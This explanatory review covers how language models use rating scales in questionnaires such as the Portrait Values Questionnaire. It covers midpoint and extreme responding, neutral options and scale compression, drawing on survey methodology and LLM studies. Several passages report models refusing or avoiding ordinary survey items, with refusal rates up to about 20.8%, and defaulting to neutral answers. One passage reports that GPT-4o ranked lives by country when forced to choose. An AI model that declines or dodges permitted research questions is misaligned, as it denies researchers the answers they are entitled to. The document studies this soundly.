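# How language models use rating scales: midpoint, extreme and anchor-label effects in value questionnaires

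## What are response styles, and how are they measured?

Psychologists measure personal values and personality traits mainly with questionnaires. A respondent reads a list of statements and rates each on an ordered scale, for instance from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each statement with its scale is a Likert item. Researchers average the ratings and treat the result as a measure of the respondent's values or traits. They now also give these questionnaires to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to describe the models themselves or to use them as stand-ins for human participants.

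An average rating is informative only if the ratings reflect the content of the statements, which they do only imperfectly. Ratings also reflect response styles, which are tendencies to use a rating scale in a particular way regardless of what the items say. Some respondents keep to the middle of any scale, others choose its ends, and others agree with most of what they read. Two respondents with identical values but different styles therefore get different scores.

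### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

Researchers give the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) to both people and language models. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed it to measure the basic values in his theory, which include security, benevolence, power and hedonism. The original theory has ten values, and a later, finer division has 19. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes versions with 21, 40 and 57 items. Each item is a short portrait of a person who considers some value important, such as "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism, and respondents rate how similar that person is to themselves. The score for each value is the average rating of the items that measure it. In the 57-item version, three items measure each of the 19 values.

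Every point on the scale has an anchor label, the words that give the point its meaning. GESIS, a German social-science institute that documents survey instruments, lists the labels of the 21-item version. Four are for degrees of likeness ("very much like me", "like me", "somewhat like me", "a little like me") and two are for unlikeness ("not like me", "not like me at all"). Schwartz deliberately put more points on the "like me" side because respondents in pretests used that side more often, and the extra points let them draw finer distinctions there.

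A six-point scale has no midpoint option. The arithmetic centre of the PVQ scale, 3.5, lies between "a little like me" and "somewhat like me", so an average of 3.5 indicates mild likeness rather than neutrality. A respondent who picked points at random would claim some likeness to the portrayed person on two items out of three.

Items also differ in keying. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item indicates a high level of the trait, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item indicates a low level. All PVQ items are forward-keyed, since each portrays someone who holds the value. The short forms in *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, which derive from the 40-item PVQ, also have no reverse scoring. A negatively worded item can still be forward-keyed. For example, agreeing with "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" raises the score for conformity.

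Many personality inventories mix forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 language models a 300-item inventory in which 33 items on neuroticism are forward-keyed ("I worry about things") and 27 are reverse-keyed ("I keep my cool"). An inventory has balanced keying if it has equal numbers of both kinds for each trait. Mixed keying can lead to misresponse, which means answering a reversed or negated item as if it were not reversed.

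### The styles and their history

Midpoint responding is choosing the central option more often than the content of the items explains. Extreme responding is the same tendency for the two end options. Directional bias is favouring one end of the scale, high or low, regardless of content. Acquiescence, or agreeing with statements regardless of content, is the special case in which the favoured end means agreement.

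The numbering of the PVQ shows why the broader term is useful. In the 21-item version that GESIS documents, 1 means "very much like me" and 6 means "not like me at all", and researchers flip the numbers before scoring. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave models the 57-item version with the opposite numbering. A respondent drawn to high numbers would reject nearly every value on the first form and endorse nearly every value on the second, while an acquiescent respondent would endorse nearly every value on both. A language model answers with a digit, so it could plausibly favor certain digits.

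The idea of response styles comes from educational testing. In the 1940s, the American psychologist Lee Cronbach found that some students were consistently more inclined than others to answer "true" on true–false exams, mainly when they were unsure. In 1946 he defined a response set as a habit or temporary disposition that makes a person answer differently than they would if the same content were presented in another form. In 1950 he proposed using other item formats, giving clearer directions, and scoring the set separately so that results could be corrected for it. Samuel Messick recounts this work in the encyclopedia article *Response Sets*. In 1958, Messick and Douglas Jackson had proposed the name "response styles" for sets that are enduring and psychologically meaningful.

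Researchers soon disputed whether such lasting styles exist. In 1965 the psychologist Leonard Rorer rejected the link to personality in "The Great Response-Style Myth". Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas (2013), in their review *Response Styles in Survey Research*, judge that later evidence of stability may be enough to answer Rorer. Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert (2010), in *The Stability of Individual Response Styles*, had the same people fill in two online questionnaires a year apart, with no items in common. Midpoint responding, extreme responding, acquiescence and its opposite all had an important stable component, and demographics explained only a small part of it. *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* (2016) reports from a German panel study that lasting traits explained on average 49% to 59% of the variance in extreme responding and acquiescence at a given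 time, which leaves roughly half to the occasion.

The evidence is stronger for some styles than for others. Kieruj and Moors (2013), in *Response style behavior*, randomly assigned members of a Dutch household panel to scales of five to eleven points. They found extreme responding at every length, but only weak signs of acquiescence. Response styles also differ between countries. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite a study in which country characteristics explained about 63% of the differences between countries in acquiescence and 75% of those in extreme responding. There is therefore no single human response style to compare a model with.

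Response styles can change a study's conclusions. Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001), in *Response styles in marketing research*, examined consumers in 11 European Union countries and found that response styles systematically shifted scale scores. The shift depended on the proportion of reverse-scored items and on how far the scale's mean lay from the midpoint. Response styles also changed correlations between traits. The correlation between health consciousness and ethnocentrism, which have no obvious theoretical link, fell from 0.28 to 0.02 when the analysis controlled for response styles.

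### Four indices

The simplest measures of response style summarise one respondent's answers. The endpoint share is the proportion of answers at either end of the scale, and the midpoint share is the proportion at the centre. The mean rating over balanced items, before the reversed ones are recoded, indicates agreement regardless of content. The within-respondent standard deviation indicates how widely the answers spread. A low value suggests scale compression, which means using a narrower range of the scale than the comparison group does.

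Balanced keying makes the raw mean informative about acquiescence. A worrier who rates "I worry about things" 5 and "I keep my cool" 1 averages 3, the midpoint of a five-point scale, and so does a calm person who gives 1 and 5. A respondent who rates both statements 4 averages one point above the midpoint. No level of neuroticism accounts for that, because half the difference between the two ratings reflects the trait. On an instrument with only forward-keyed items, like the PVQ, the raw mean mixes acquiescence with how important the values are to the respondent. This is one reason value researchers often centre scores by subtracting each respondent's mean rating.

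A respondent who ignored the items and chose among *k* points with equal probability would produce these values in the long run:

| Index | Random answers on *k* points | *k* = 5 | *k* = 6 | *k* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint share | 2/*k* | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Midpoint share | 1/*k* if *k* is odd | 0.20 | no midpoint | 0.14 |
| Mean raw rating | (*k* + 1)/2 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Standard deviation | √((*k*² − 1)/12) | 1.41 | 1.71 | 2.00 |

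Ten answers on a five-point scale might be 3, 3, 4, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 5, 3. Six are 3s, so the midpoint share is 0.6, compared with an expected 0.2 if answers were picked at random. Only one is a 1 or a 5, so the endpoint share is 0.1, compared with an expected 0.4. The mean is 3.3 and the standard deviation is 0.78, little more than half of what random answers would give. Ten answers is a small sample, but a random responder would give six or more 3s only about six times in a thousand.

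The calculation rules out random answering but does not establish a style, because a person with moderate opinions on all ten subjects would answer the same way. Messick lists several reasons for choosing the middle category: reluctance to reveal a position, indecision over a hard choice, indifference to a dull one, or a particular reading of the label. Only some of these are habits of scale use. Midpoint and extreme responding are defined as choosing those categories "more often than the content explains", and a count of answers cannot show how often the content explains the choice.

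The endpoint share, the proportion of answers at either end of the scale, has the same weakness. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* (2022) reports that it correlated highly with actual ability. Able respondents chose the ends of the scale when an option was clearly right or clearly wrong, so correcting for "extreme responding" would have removed part of the skill under study.

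One way around the problem is to count answers across items that have little to do with each other. Someone with extreme views on immigration will give extreme answers to all five items on immigration, but hardly anyone holds extreme views on everything. Kieruj and Moors applied this reasoning, which comes from the marketing researcher Eric Greenleaf, and selected 18 of 121 attitude items that correlated with each other below 0.30. Their count of extreme answers on these items correlated between 0.37 and 0.49 with a statistical estimate of extreme responding from different questions, so the two measures overlap but are not interchangeable. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas recommend at least five such items per style in ordinary surveys, and 10 to 14 when studying response style itself. A value questionnaire alone is a poor source of such items because it has several items on each value.

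### How researchers question a model

Researchers must also decide whether a language model should answer as itself (default mode) or as a person described in the prompt (persona mode). Rozen and colleagues used a basic prompt with little more than the PVQ instructions, and four others that added a name, demographic details, a short biography or a value to emphasise. Studies of simulated respondents often report an alignment score, which measures how closely the model's survey answers match people's. This score reflects how the model uses the scale as well as its grasp of opinions.

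The context, or the text the model sees when it answers, also matters. Rozen and colleagues presented all 57 items at once, which is closer to what a human respondent sees, because they wanted to know whether the answers within one session were consistent with each other in the way one person's would be. In their main condition, Meyer and colleagues put each item in a fresh chat to isolate the reaction to that item, since earlier answers could not influence later ones.

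The measured response style also depends on how researchers read the model's answer. A model generates text piece by piece, and before each piece it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Researchers can record either the digit the model writes or the probability of each digit. Suppose the probabilities for 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10 on each of ten items. At temperature zero, the setting at which the model always gives its most probable answer, it answers 3 every time, so the midpoint share is 1.0. The share calculated from the probabilities is 0.4. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how often 3 is the most probable answer and the second measures the average probability of 3. A comparison between two models therefore needs the same method for both.

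Repeated runs of one model are still answers from a single respondent. Rozen and colleagues ran each prompt 300 times, at temperature zero and again at 0.7, where the choice of words is partly random. When the prompt is unchanged, every run draws on the same set of probabilities from the same trained model, so more runs only give a more precise estimate of those probabilities. In a sample of people, the spread comes largely from individuals who differ in what they value. The basic prompt did not produce a human-like population in the models studied, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, both long since superseded. Persona prompts came much closer, especially the one that named a value to emphasise, but much of the spread then comes from the researcher's choice of personas.

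Meyer and colleagues count each of their 56 models as a single respondent, giving a sample of 56. This avoids treating repeated answers from one model as if they came from different respondents. It also counts two sizes of the same Llama model as separate individuals, although models from one developer may share training data and methods and so be less independent than two strangers in a survey. Meyer and colleagues consider it an open question what counts as an individual when the respondents are models.

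## Do language models overuse the middle of the scale?

Many models overuse the middle of the scale, but not on every kind of question. The clearest evidence comes from studies in persona mode, where researchers can compare the models' answers with those of the people they imitate. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which covers ordinary language models and a group it calls decision models, reports that every model chose the midpoint at least as often as the human respondents, and most chose it clearly more often.

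In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were given consumers' demographic details and used a five-point scale to rate those consumers' intention to buy various products. Both models typically answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, whereas most of the real answers were 4 or 5. The models' occasional 2s and 4s still matched people's product preferences fairly well. Changing the prompt to draw out higher ratings brought the spread of answers closer to the human one but made the ranking of products worse. A model that keeps to the middle may therefore still distinguish between items, within a very narrow range.

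The wording of the prompt also affects how often models choose the midpoint. In pilot runs for *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), models answered work questionnaires as Lithuanian employees. Several defaulted to 3 on five-point items unless the prompt told them to use the full scale and not to adjust their answers for social desirability. This suggests that 3 served partly as a safe answer.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked ten commercial models questions from the European Social Survey and found that, in default mode, some chose neutral middle options more often than others.

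### Models that avoid the middle

Other results from 2026 point the opposite way. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), Claude and GPT-4o avoided the middle of the scale, while people used it. The models rated "Person X", a character in scenarios about three professions, on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Human ratings from a 2019 study spread widely and fairly evenly around that midpoint, with a median of 3.5 in the scenario about a butcher, for example. The models' ratings clustered towards the bottom of the scale, Claude's more tightly than GPT-4o's.

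*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) examines moral dilemmas with two possible actions, one of which breaks a rule. Older models such as Llama 2 7B often gave the rule-breaking action a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, while newer and larger models, including GPT-5.1, mostly gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. This is evidence about how decisively models choose, not how they use rating scales, because a choice between two actions has no midpoint. It does count against the idea that models answer in the middle because they don't lean either way on value questions.

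GPT-4o answered 3 for most consumers but rated Person X well below the midpoint, so it does not always favour the middle of the scale. Midpoint use on one questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to midpoint use on another. A plausible explanation is that the prompts differ in how much relevant information they give. A few demographic details are weak evidence of whether someone will buy a product, so the middle is a cautious guess. A scenario that invites moral criticism gives the model more basis for a rating away from the midpoint.

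A score near the middle is not evidence of midpoint responding either. In Meyer and colleagues' personality data, the models' estimated traits cluster near the midpoint, while people's vary widely. But a model that rates both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" 5 gets a neuroticism score of 3 without choosing the midpoint, because the second item is reverse-scored.

### What happens when researchers add a midpoint

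Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested the effect of a midpoint by changing the scale while keeping the question the same. They gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They added a middle option, such as "Neutral", to questions with an even number of options and removed the middle option from questions with an odd number. Each model answered each version 25 times. Together with other changes to wording and format, this produced 167,400 interviews.

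They then measured how far the average answer lay from the centre of the scale. All nine models' averages were closer to the centre on the five-point scale, which has a midpoint, than on the four-point scale, by 0.16 to 0.53 scale points. The models diverged when the scale went from ten to eleven points. The averages of Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro moved 1.11 points towards the centre, while that of Phi-3.5-mini moved 1.60 points away from it.

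Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that larger models shifted towards the centre at every scale length, while smaller ones were inconsistent or unaffected. Their figures show a less clear split by size. They count Mistral 7B as a larger model but not Qwen2.5 7B, which is about the same size. Two other small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Yi-1.5 6B, also shifted towards the centre at every length.

An average near the centre can also come from answers split between the two ends, so in *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) also counted midpoint answers. On a five-point scale, six of the nine models (67%) chose the midpoint significantly more often than random choice would. On an eleven-point scale, where random choice would pick the midpoint one time in eleven, eight models (89%) did so, all except the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B. Newer models have since superseded all nine.

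Random choice is a weak standard of comparison, because people do not answer at random either. The 25 repetitions also add no information for some models, because Phi, Mistral and Yi gave the same answer each time a ten-point question was repeated.

Models favour the middle even when there is no question to answer. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), models simply picked a number. When the range was 1 to 5, the most common answer was 3 in 30 of 33 tests of instruction-tuned models, the kind behind chatbots, and in 13 of 16 tests of base models, which lack that extra training. When the range was 1 to 100, the instruction-tuned models no longer favoured the middle. A 3 on a five-point item may therefore be partly due to the digit rather than the label "neutral". Researchers could check this by replacing the digits with letters, or by numbering the options so that the neutral one is not 3.

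### Does a neutral option hide a preference?

Including or omitting a midpoint can change a study's conclusion as well as its averages. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, without letting it answer that the lives were of equal worth. They concluded that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States.

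Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the lack of a neutral option had affected the result. They asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one country or another, for every pair of 11 countries, three times in each order. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose that option for every pair, so all the countries received the same score. On a four-point scale without that option, some countries scored higher than others.

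The neutral option may hide a preference. If GPT-4o had chosen at random on the four-point scale, the countries' average scores should have been roughly equal there too. Asking about each pair in both orders should also cancel any bias towards the option listed first. Something about the countries therefore seems to have influenced the choices, and training against offensive comparisons may have taught the model to give the neutral answer whenever it is available.

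Khan and colleagues favour the other explanation, that the forced format creates the preference. The spacing of the four-point scale gives this some support. On a range from 0 to 1, its options fall at 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, so even the slightest preference is scored at least 0.17 away from neutral. If a trivial association with a country's name consistently broke ties, it would produce a visible ranking.

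Removing an option can also change how a model divides its answers among the others. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates this with a question about the importance of family. With all the options present, a model might give "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%, a ratio of 12 to 1. If "not at all important", which had very little probability, were removed, the figures might become 75% and 15%, or 5 to 1. Similarly, when a model gives neutral answers on a five-point scale but produces a ranking on a four-point one, removing the midpoint may have created the ranking rather than revealed it.

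Evidence from tests of social bias fits the first reading better. According to *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), adding a neutral option such as "Prefer not to answer" rarely changed the measured preference between groups by more than 5 percentage points. How often a model took the option also did not predict how strongly it favoured one group. A model can therefore choose the neutral option often and still favour one group in its other answers. This could not be checked for GPT-4o in the experiment on lives, because all of its answers were neutral.

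A further test could keep the neutral option but set one life against ten. A model that values all lives equally should choose the ten. If it still answered "No preference", the neutral answer would look like a refusal to compare lives rather than a judgement that they are equal.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) offered neutral answers to 24 models on a wider range of questions. The models compared 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, two at a time, and could choose either value, "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral. When the models chose between actions in concrete dilemmas, with the same two neutral options, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly took a side, while versions of Mistral 3 8B nearly always gave a neutral answer. The neutral options were always listed last, and since position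 can affect a model's choice, some of these rates may be too high or too low.

In the same experiment, when Llama 3.1 405B had to take a side on every question, its ranking of the values in the abstract comparisons correlated only about 0.2 with the ranking implied by its choices in the dilemmas. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the abstract comparisons and ranked the values using only the other answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. It also rose markedly for other models. The preferences that models expressed only when forced therefore seem to have been largely noise, since those they expressed despite having a neutral option carried over to the dilemmas. This supports the view that a forced format creates many of the preferences it appears to measure.

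### What a middle answer can mean

Even a midpoint answer that responds to the question can mean several things. On a scale with a single middle option, all of these meanings get the same number, so telling them apart requires a different design.

| Meaning | What the respondent might say | Design that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | "Both matter equally." | Offer "equal" as a separate option, or improve one side slightly and see whether the answer changes |
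| Balance between considerations | "It depends on the case." | Offer "depends" as a separate option, or add details and see whether the answer changes |
| Refusal | "I would rather not say." | Offer "prefer not to answer", or let the model answer in its own words |
| The item does not apply | "I have no leisure time." | Offer "does not apply to me", and compare default mode with persona mode |

The distinction between indifference and balance matters in practice. In the experiment by Mahajan and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B chose "equal preference" in about 70% of cases, while Qwen 3 8B chose mainly "depends". On an ordinary five-point scale, the two models would have looked much alike.

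People also respond to such differences in wording. Stefkovics and Höhne (2024), in *Examining the Link between the ‘Middle Means Typical’ Heuristic and Answer Behavior*, randomly assigned 4,679 members of a German panel to different versions of a five-point scale. For the statement "I tend to criticize others", 41% chose the middle when it was labeled "it depends", compared with 25% to 27% when it was labeled "neither/nor". The other labels also differed slightly, so the middle label may not explain the whole gap. Still, the midpoints of two five-point scales can mean different things.

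Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, argue that a middle category is not the same as an explicit option not to answer. They had GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model respond freely to political statements, and a third model sorted the responses into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". They then estimated how likely each model was to decline each item, and estimated its political leaning from the answers it did give. The unmodified models often avoided the question rather than taking a side. Both tested models are old, and the sorting scheme could not distinguish balanced answers from refusals because it had no category for balance.

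More recent models still refuse at very different rates. Wightman and colleagues asked for a whole number but let the models reply in other ways, which made refusals visible. Refusal rates ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Many surveys offer "don't know" as an alternative to the scale. Survey researchers expect undecided people to move to the middle when this option is removed, an effect they call opinion floating. Rupprecht and colleagues tested this on their nine models. With "don't know" available, Qwen2.5 7B gave no usable answer on the scale in 40% of interviews, and in 91% of those about elections. Without it, the figures fell to about 6% and zero. Qwen's average moved about half a point towards the centre on four-point questions but hardly at all on five-point and ten-point ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro shifted little, and no model showed opinion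 floating consistently. Removing "don't know" can turn a model's refusals into apparent opinions, but those opinions do not reliably fall in the middle.

None of these experiments offered the option "does not apply to me", although many items in value questionnaires, such as the PVQ item about having a good time, presuppose a human life. The middle of the PVQ scale stands for mild likeness to the person described, so a model will appear to hold a value mildly even if it chose a middle answer because it was indifferent, undecided or unwilling to answer, or because the item did not fit it.

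## Do language models use the ends of the scale as often as people do?

When language models are given descriptions of real people and answer as them, they choose the ends of the scale far less often than those people do. The most detailed evidence comes from two 2026 audits by Mantas Lukauskas and Viktorija Šarkauskaitė, *Plausible but Not Valid* and its follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid*. Both had models fill in a questionnaire as Lithuanian employees and compared the results with the employees' own answers.

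### How the audits worked

The human data come from 263 employees who completed an anonymous online survey in March and April 2020, during Lithuania's first COVID-19 lockdown. The survey had 68 items from four questionnaires: 18 on work performance, 18 on attitudes to change, 15 on engagement with change and 17 on engagement with work. The items on engagement with work use a seven-point scale, and the rest use a five-point scale. None of the questionnaires measures values.

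For the original audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė selected 100 of these employees and described each in an 11-field profile, which included age, education, managerial position, sector, and the employee's ratings of how intense and how personally relevant recent changes at work had been. They gave a model the profile, the scale labels and all 68 items in Lithuanian, but not the employee's own answers. The model returned 68 numbers in one reply. The audit covered 37 models released between late 2024 and mid-2026.

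The standard prompt included the instruction to use the full scale from the pilot runs, so the results describe models that had been asked to use all of it.

### Endpoint and midpoint shares

The average model chose an endpoint for about 5% of items and the midpoint for about 38%, while people chose an endpoint for 27% and the midpoint for 21%. Random answers on this mix of scales would give about 37% endpoints and 19% midpoints, so people also avoid the ends a little, but much less than models do. The standard deviation of a simulated employee's 68 answers averaged 0.79 scale points, compared with 1.19 for a real employee.

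All 37 models chose the ends of the scale less often than people did, chose the midpoint more often, and had a smaller standard deviation. The difference in endpoint use ranged from 12 percentage points for the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast to 27 for Claude Opus 4.8, which almost never chose an end. The difference in midpoint use ranged from 5 percentage points for DeepSeek 3.2 to 29 for MiniMax M3 and Nova 2 Lite. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human standard deviation, at 0.16 scale points below it.

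MiniMax M3 chose an endpoint for only about 1% of items, even though it had the highest overall score for similarity to the human data. That score combines answer distributions, correlations between items, reliability and other statistics. The correlations do not capture how rarely a model uses the endpoints, because they stay the same when every answer moves proportionally closer to the centre.

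The follow-up used the same 100 profiles, added 11 newer models and rescored the older ones. This gave 47 ordinary language models with enough complete answers, and their median endpoint share was 0.03. The share was 0.024 for gpt-5.4-mini and 0.270 for people, which means that, on average, the model chose an end of the scale on fewer than two of the 68 items and people did so on about 18.

Newer models showed no sign of using the ends of the scale more as people do. The median endpoint share was 0.02 for the 11 newer models and 0.04 for the older ones, but this difference could be due to chance. The newer models' answers to the same item also varied less between simulated employees. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė treat these comparisons as exploratory, and none remains significant after correction for the number of tests.

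The follow-up also corrected an error in how the original audit scored reverse-keyed items, and the correction changed the ranking of the models. It did not change the endpoint and midpoint shares, because reversing answers on a five-point scale swaps 1 and 5 and leaves 3 unchanged.

### Decision models

The follow-up also tested 14 decision models, a type of language model that became available in September and October 2026. A decision model returns a probability for each point of a rating scale instead of writing an answer. For the item "I can plan my work so that I finish it on time", with labels from "never" to "always", the model Jev 1.13 gave one employee the probabilities 0.01, 0.15, 0.53, 0.30 and 0.01.

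To turn these probabilities into one answer, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė by default multiplied each scale point by its probability, added the results and rounded the sum. In the example the sum is 3.15, so the answer is 3. With this method, the decision models' endpoint shares ranged from almost zero to 0.196 and their midpoint shares from 0.22 to 0.43.

| Respondents | Endpoint share | Midpoint share | Spread between respondents (people = 1) |
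|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.27 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Median of 47 ordinary models | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna, written answers | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| GPT-6 Luna, decision model | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Solar Decide Flash (decision model) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Mercury Decide (decision model) | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Clef (decision model) | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
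| Kev 4B (decision model) | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

Clef chose the midpoint about as often as people did but almost never chose an end, so most of its answers lay between the midpoint and the ends. A model can therefore avoid the ends without favouring the middle. Solar Decide Flash came closest to people in how often it chose an end, but it agreed with statements far more than people did, and its answers to the same item varied only about a third as much as people's from one employee to another.

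Part of the decision models' compression comes from rounding. On a five-point scale, the probability-weighted sum of the ratings rounds to 5 only if it reaches 4.5, which requires a probability of at least 0.5 for 5 even if all the remaining probability is on 4. If 27% of people answer 5 to an item, a model that gave 5 exactly that probability for every employee would never answer 5.

In the follow-up, rounding made the distribution of predicted answers much less like the human one. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a statistical model to the answers of the other 163 employees and used it to predict answers from the same 100 profiles. They scored how closely the distribution of answers to each item matched the human one, with 1 as a perfect match. After rounding, the statistical model scored 0.64 and the decision models 0.59 to 0.78. When the researchers instead drew each answer at random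 according to its probabilities, the statistical model scored 0.99 and the decision models 0.83 to 0.96.

Even a predictor trained on real employees gives answers unlike theirs once its predictions are rounded. The low share of endpoint answers from decision models is therefore weak evidence that the models underestimate how likely extreme answers are. Drawing answers at random from the predictions also distorts the results, because it weakens the correlations between items. Ordinary models write their answers directly, so rounding cannot explain why their answers are less spread out than people's.

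GPT-6 Luna chose the midpoint for 45% of items when it wrote its answers and for 27% as a decision model. The two versions may not be the same underlying model, and their prompts also differed, so the answer format may not be the only cause of the gap.

### Can a prompt widen the answers?

The original audit tested two remedies on six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One was a stronger instruction to use the extremes, vary answers as a real person would, and avoid being too agreeable or consistent. The other was to show the model the complete answer sheets of three real employees it did not have to simulate.

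| Condition | Standard deviation within a respondent | Endpoint share | Midpoint share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Standard prompt | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Stronger instruction | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Three human answer sheets | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

The instruction closed almost half of the gap between models and people in standard deviation, but only about a quarter of the gap in endpoint use. The models' tendency to agree regardless of content rose slightly, although the prompt included a warning against this. The models spread their answers more widely, but the correlations between items came no closer to the human ones. The answer sheets had practically no effect.

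Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that the problem is structural rather than a result of the prompt, but their evidence supports only a narrower claim. Instructions do affect scale use, since the endpoint share more than doubled, but these two prompts did not make it match people's. The researchers tested one wording of the instruction, and three answer sheets are a small sample for inferring how a population answers.

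In the same study, varying the temperature from 0 to 1.5 on five models had no clear effect on overall similarity to the human data, though two of the models ignored the setting. The result does not show whether a higher temperature would produce more extreme answers.

### Three meanings of low variance

Researchers often say that simulated survey answers have "low variance", but the phrase can mean three things. One respondent may use only a few points of the scale. Different simulated people may give similar answers to the same item. Or a model may give the same answers when it simulates the same person again.

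| What varies little | Measure | People | Models | Where measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One respondent's answers to different items | Standard deviation over 68 items | 1.19 | 0.79 on average | Original audit; both audits also count endpoints and midpoints |
| Different respondents' answers to one item | Standard deviation relative to people | 1.00 | 0.54 for the median ordinary model | Both audits |
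| Repeated answers for one respondent | Agreement of questionnaire scores between runs (1 = perfect) | 0.78 in published studies | 0.52 to 0.93 | Original audit; the follow-up repeats the test for decision models |

How much of the scale each simulated employee uses does not determine how much the employees differ from one another. If a model answered 1 to half the items and 5 to the other half, and gave the same answers for every employee, each employee would use both ends of the scale but all of them would be identical. If it answered 3 to every item for one employee and 4 to every item for another, the two would differ, but each would use only one scale point.

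A language model can match people's average answer while missing the differences between them. On the item "I don't like changes", eight of 30 employees answered 1, thirteen answered 2, eight answered 3 and one answered 4. GPT-5.4-mini answered 2 in 552 of 560 attempts across these employees. Its mean was 1.99, close to the human mean of 2.07.

More variation does not guarantee better answers. On the same item, Gemini 3 Flash used all five points, and its answers varied slightly more between employees than the real ones did. But its answers depended almost entirely on how relevant the changes were to the employee according to the profile, and were almost unrelated to the employee's actual answer.

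The way researchers write personas also affects how much simulated groups differ. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 respondents per country with four open-weight models, using questions from the World Values Survey and a personality test. When the prompt named only the country, the differences between countries' answer distributions were 184% to 501% as large as those among people. With detailed personas drawn from a fixed list of attributes, they were only 14% to 59% as large.

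The exaggerated differences probably reflect too little variety within each country. All 300 respondents from a country had the same prompt, so their answers could cluster on one or two scale points, and countries with different clusters would look far apart. The shrinkage is partly artificial, as Chae and colleagues acknowledge, because they drew the personas' attributes without regard to country, which gave the simulated countries similar populations from the start.

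The original audit measured repetition by having 31 models answer 20 times for each of the 30 employees. The 20 answers to "I don't like changes" for one employee had an average standard deviation of only 0.21 points. In the follow-up, decision models gave the same rounded answer to between 89% and 100% of items when asked again about 20 employees.

Reliable human respondents also repeat their answers, so repetition alone is not a fault. But the consistency makes models look more certain about individuals than they should be. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that, for all 31 models, a model's answers for the whole group predicted an employee's real answers better than its 20 attempts to answer as that employee.

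Models can be more or less consistent than people. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave the same answer to a repeated personality item about 73% of the time, compared with 54% for a Qwen model and 99% for a Gemma model.

### How far does the compression generalise?

The follow-up audit confirms the result for more models but not for other people or other items, because both audits use the same human sample and the same questionnaires. The people sampled were employees who volunteered for an online survey, and 76% of them were women. The main runs used minimal reasoning, which means the models did little or no step-by-step thinking before they answered.

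The language of the questionnaire could also affect how often models use the endpoints. When the original audit repeated the questionnaire in English for 30 of the employees, the models' average answer to an item moved by 0.26 points, about five times the difference between repeated runs in Lithuanian. This shift does not show whether endpoint use changed.

Models also appear to compress the scale in other surveys. In the study of purchase intentions described earlier, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash almost never used either end of a five-point scale. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* found that every model it tested left out some answer categories that people used in the European Social Survey. On one immigration question, people used all eleven positions, while an OpenAI model used only 6 to 10.

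The immigration result also shows that a model's answers can be compressed towards one end of the scale rather than the centre. The survey normally numbers its eleven-point scales from 0 to 10, and on that numbering the OpenAI model used the top end and never the midpoint. Someone who counted only endpoint answers could miss how narrow this range was.

It is therefore reasonable to expect a model to use the ends of the scale less often than people do when it answers opinion or work questions from a demographic profile. The size of the gap is less likely to hold in other studies, because people's use of the ends varies between countries and questionnaires. The midpoint results cannot be applied directly to the PVQ, which has no midpoint.

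### Models answering as themselves

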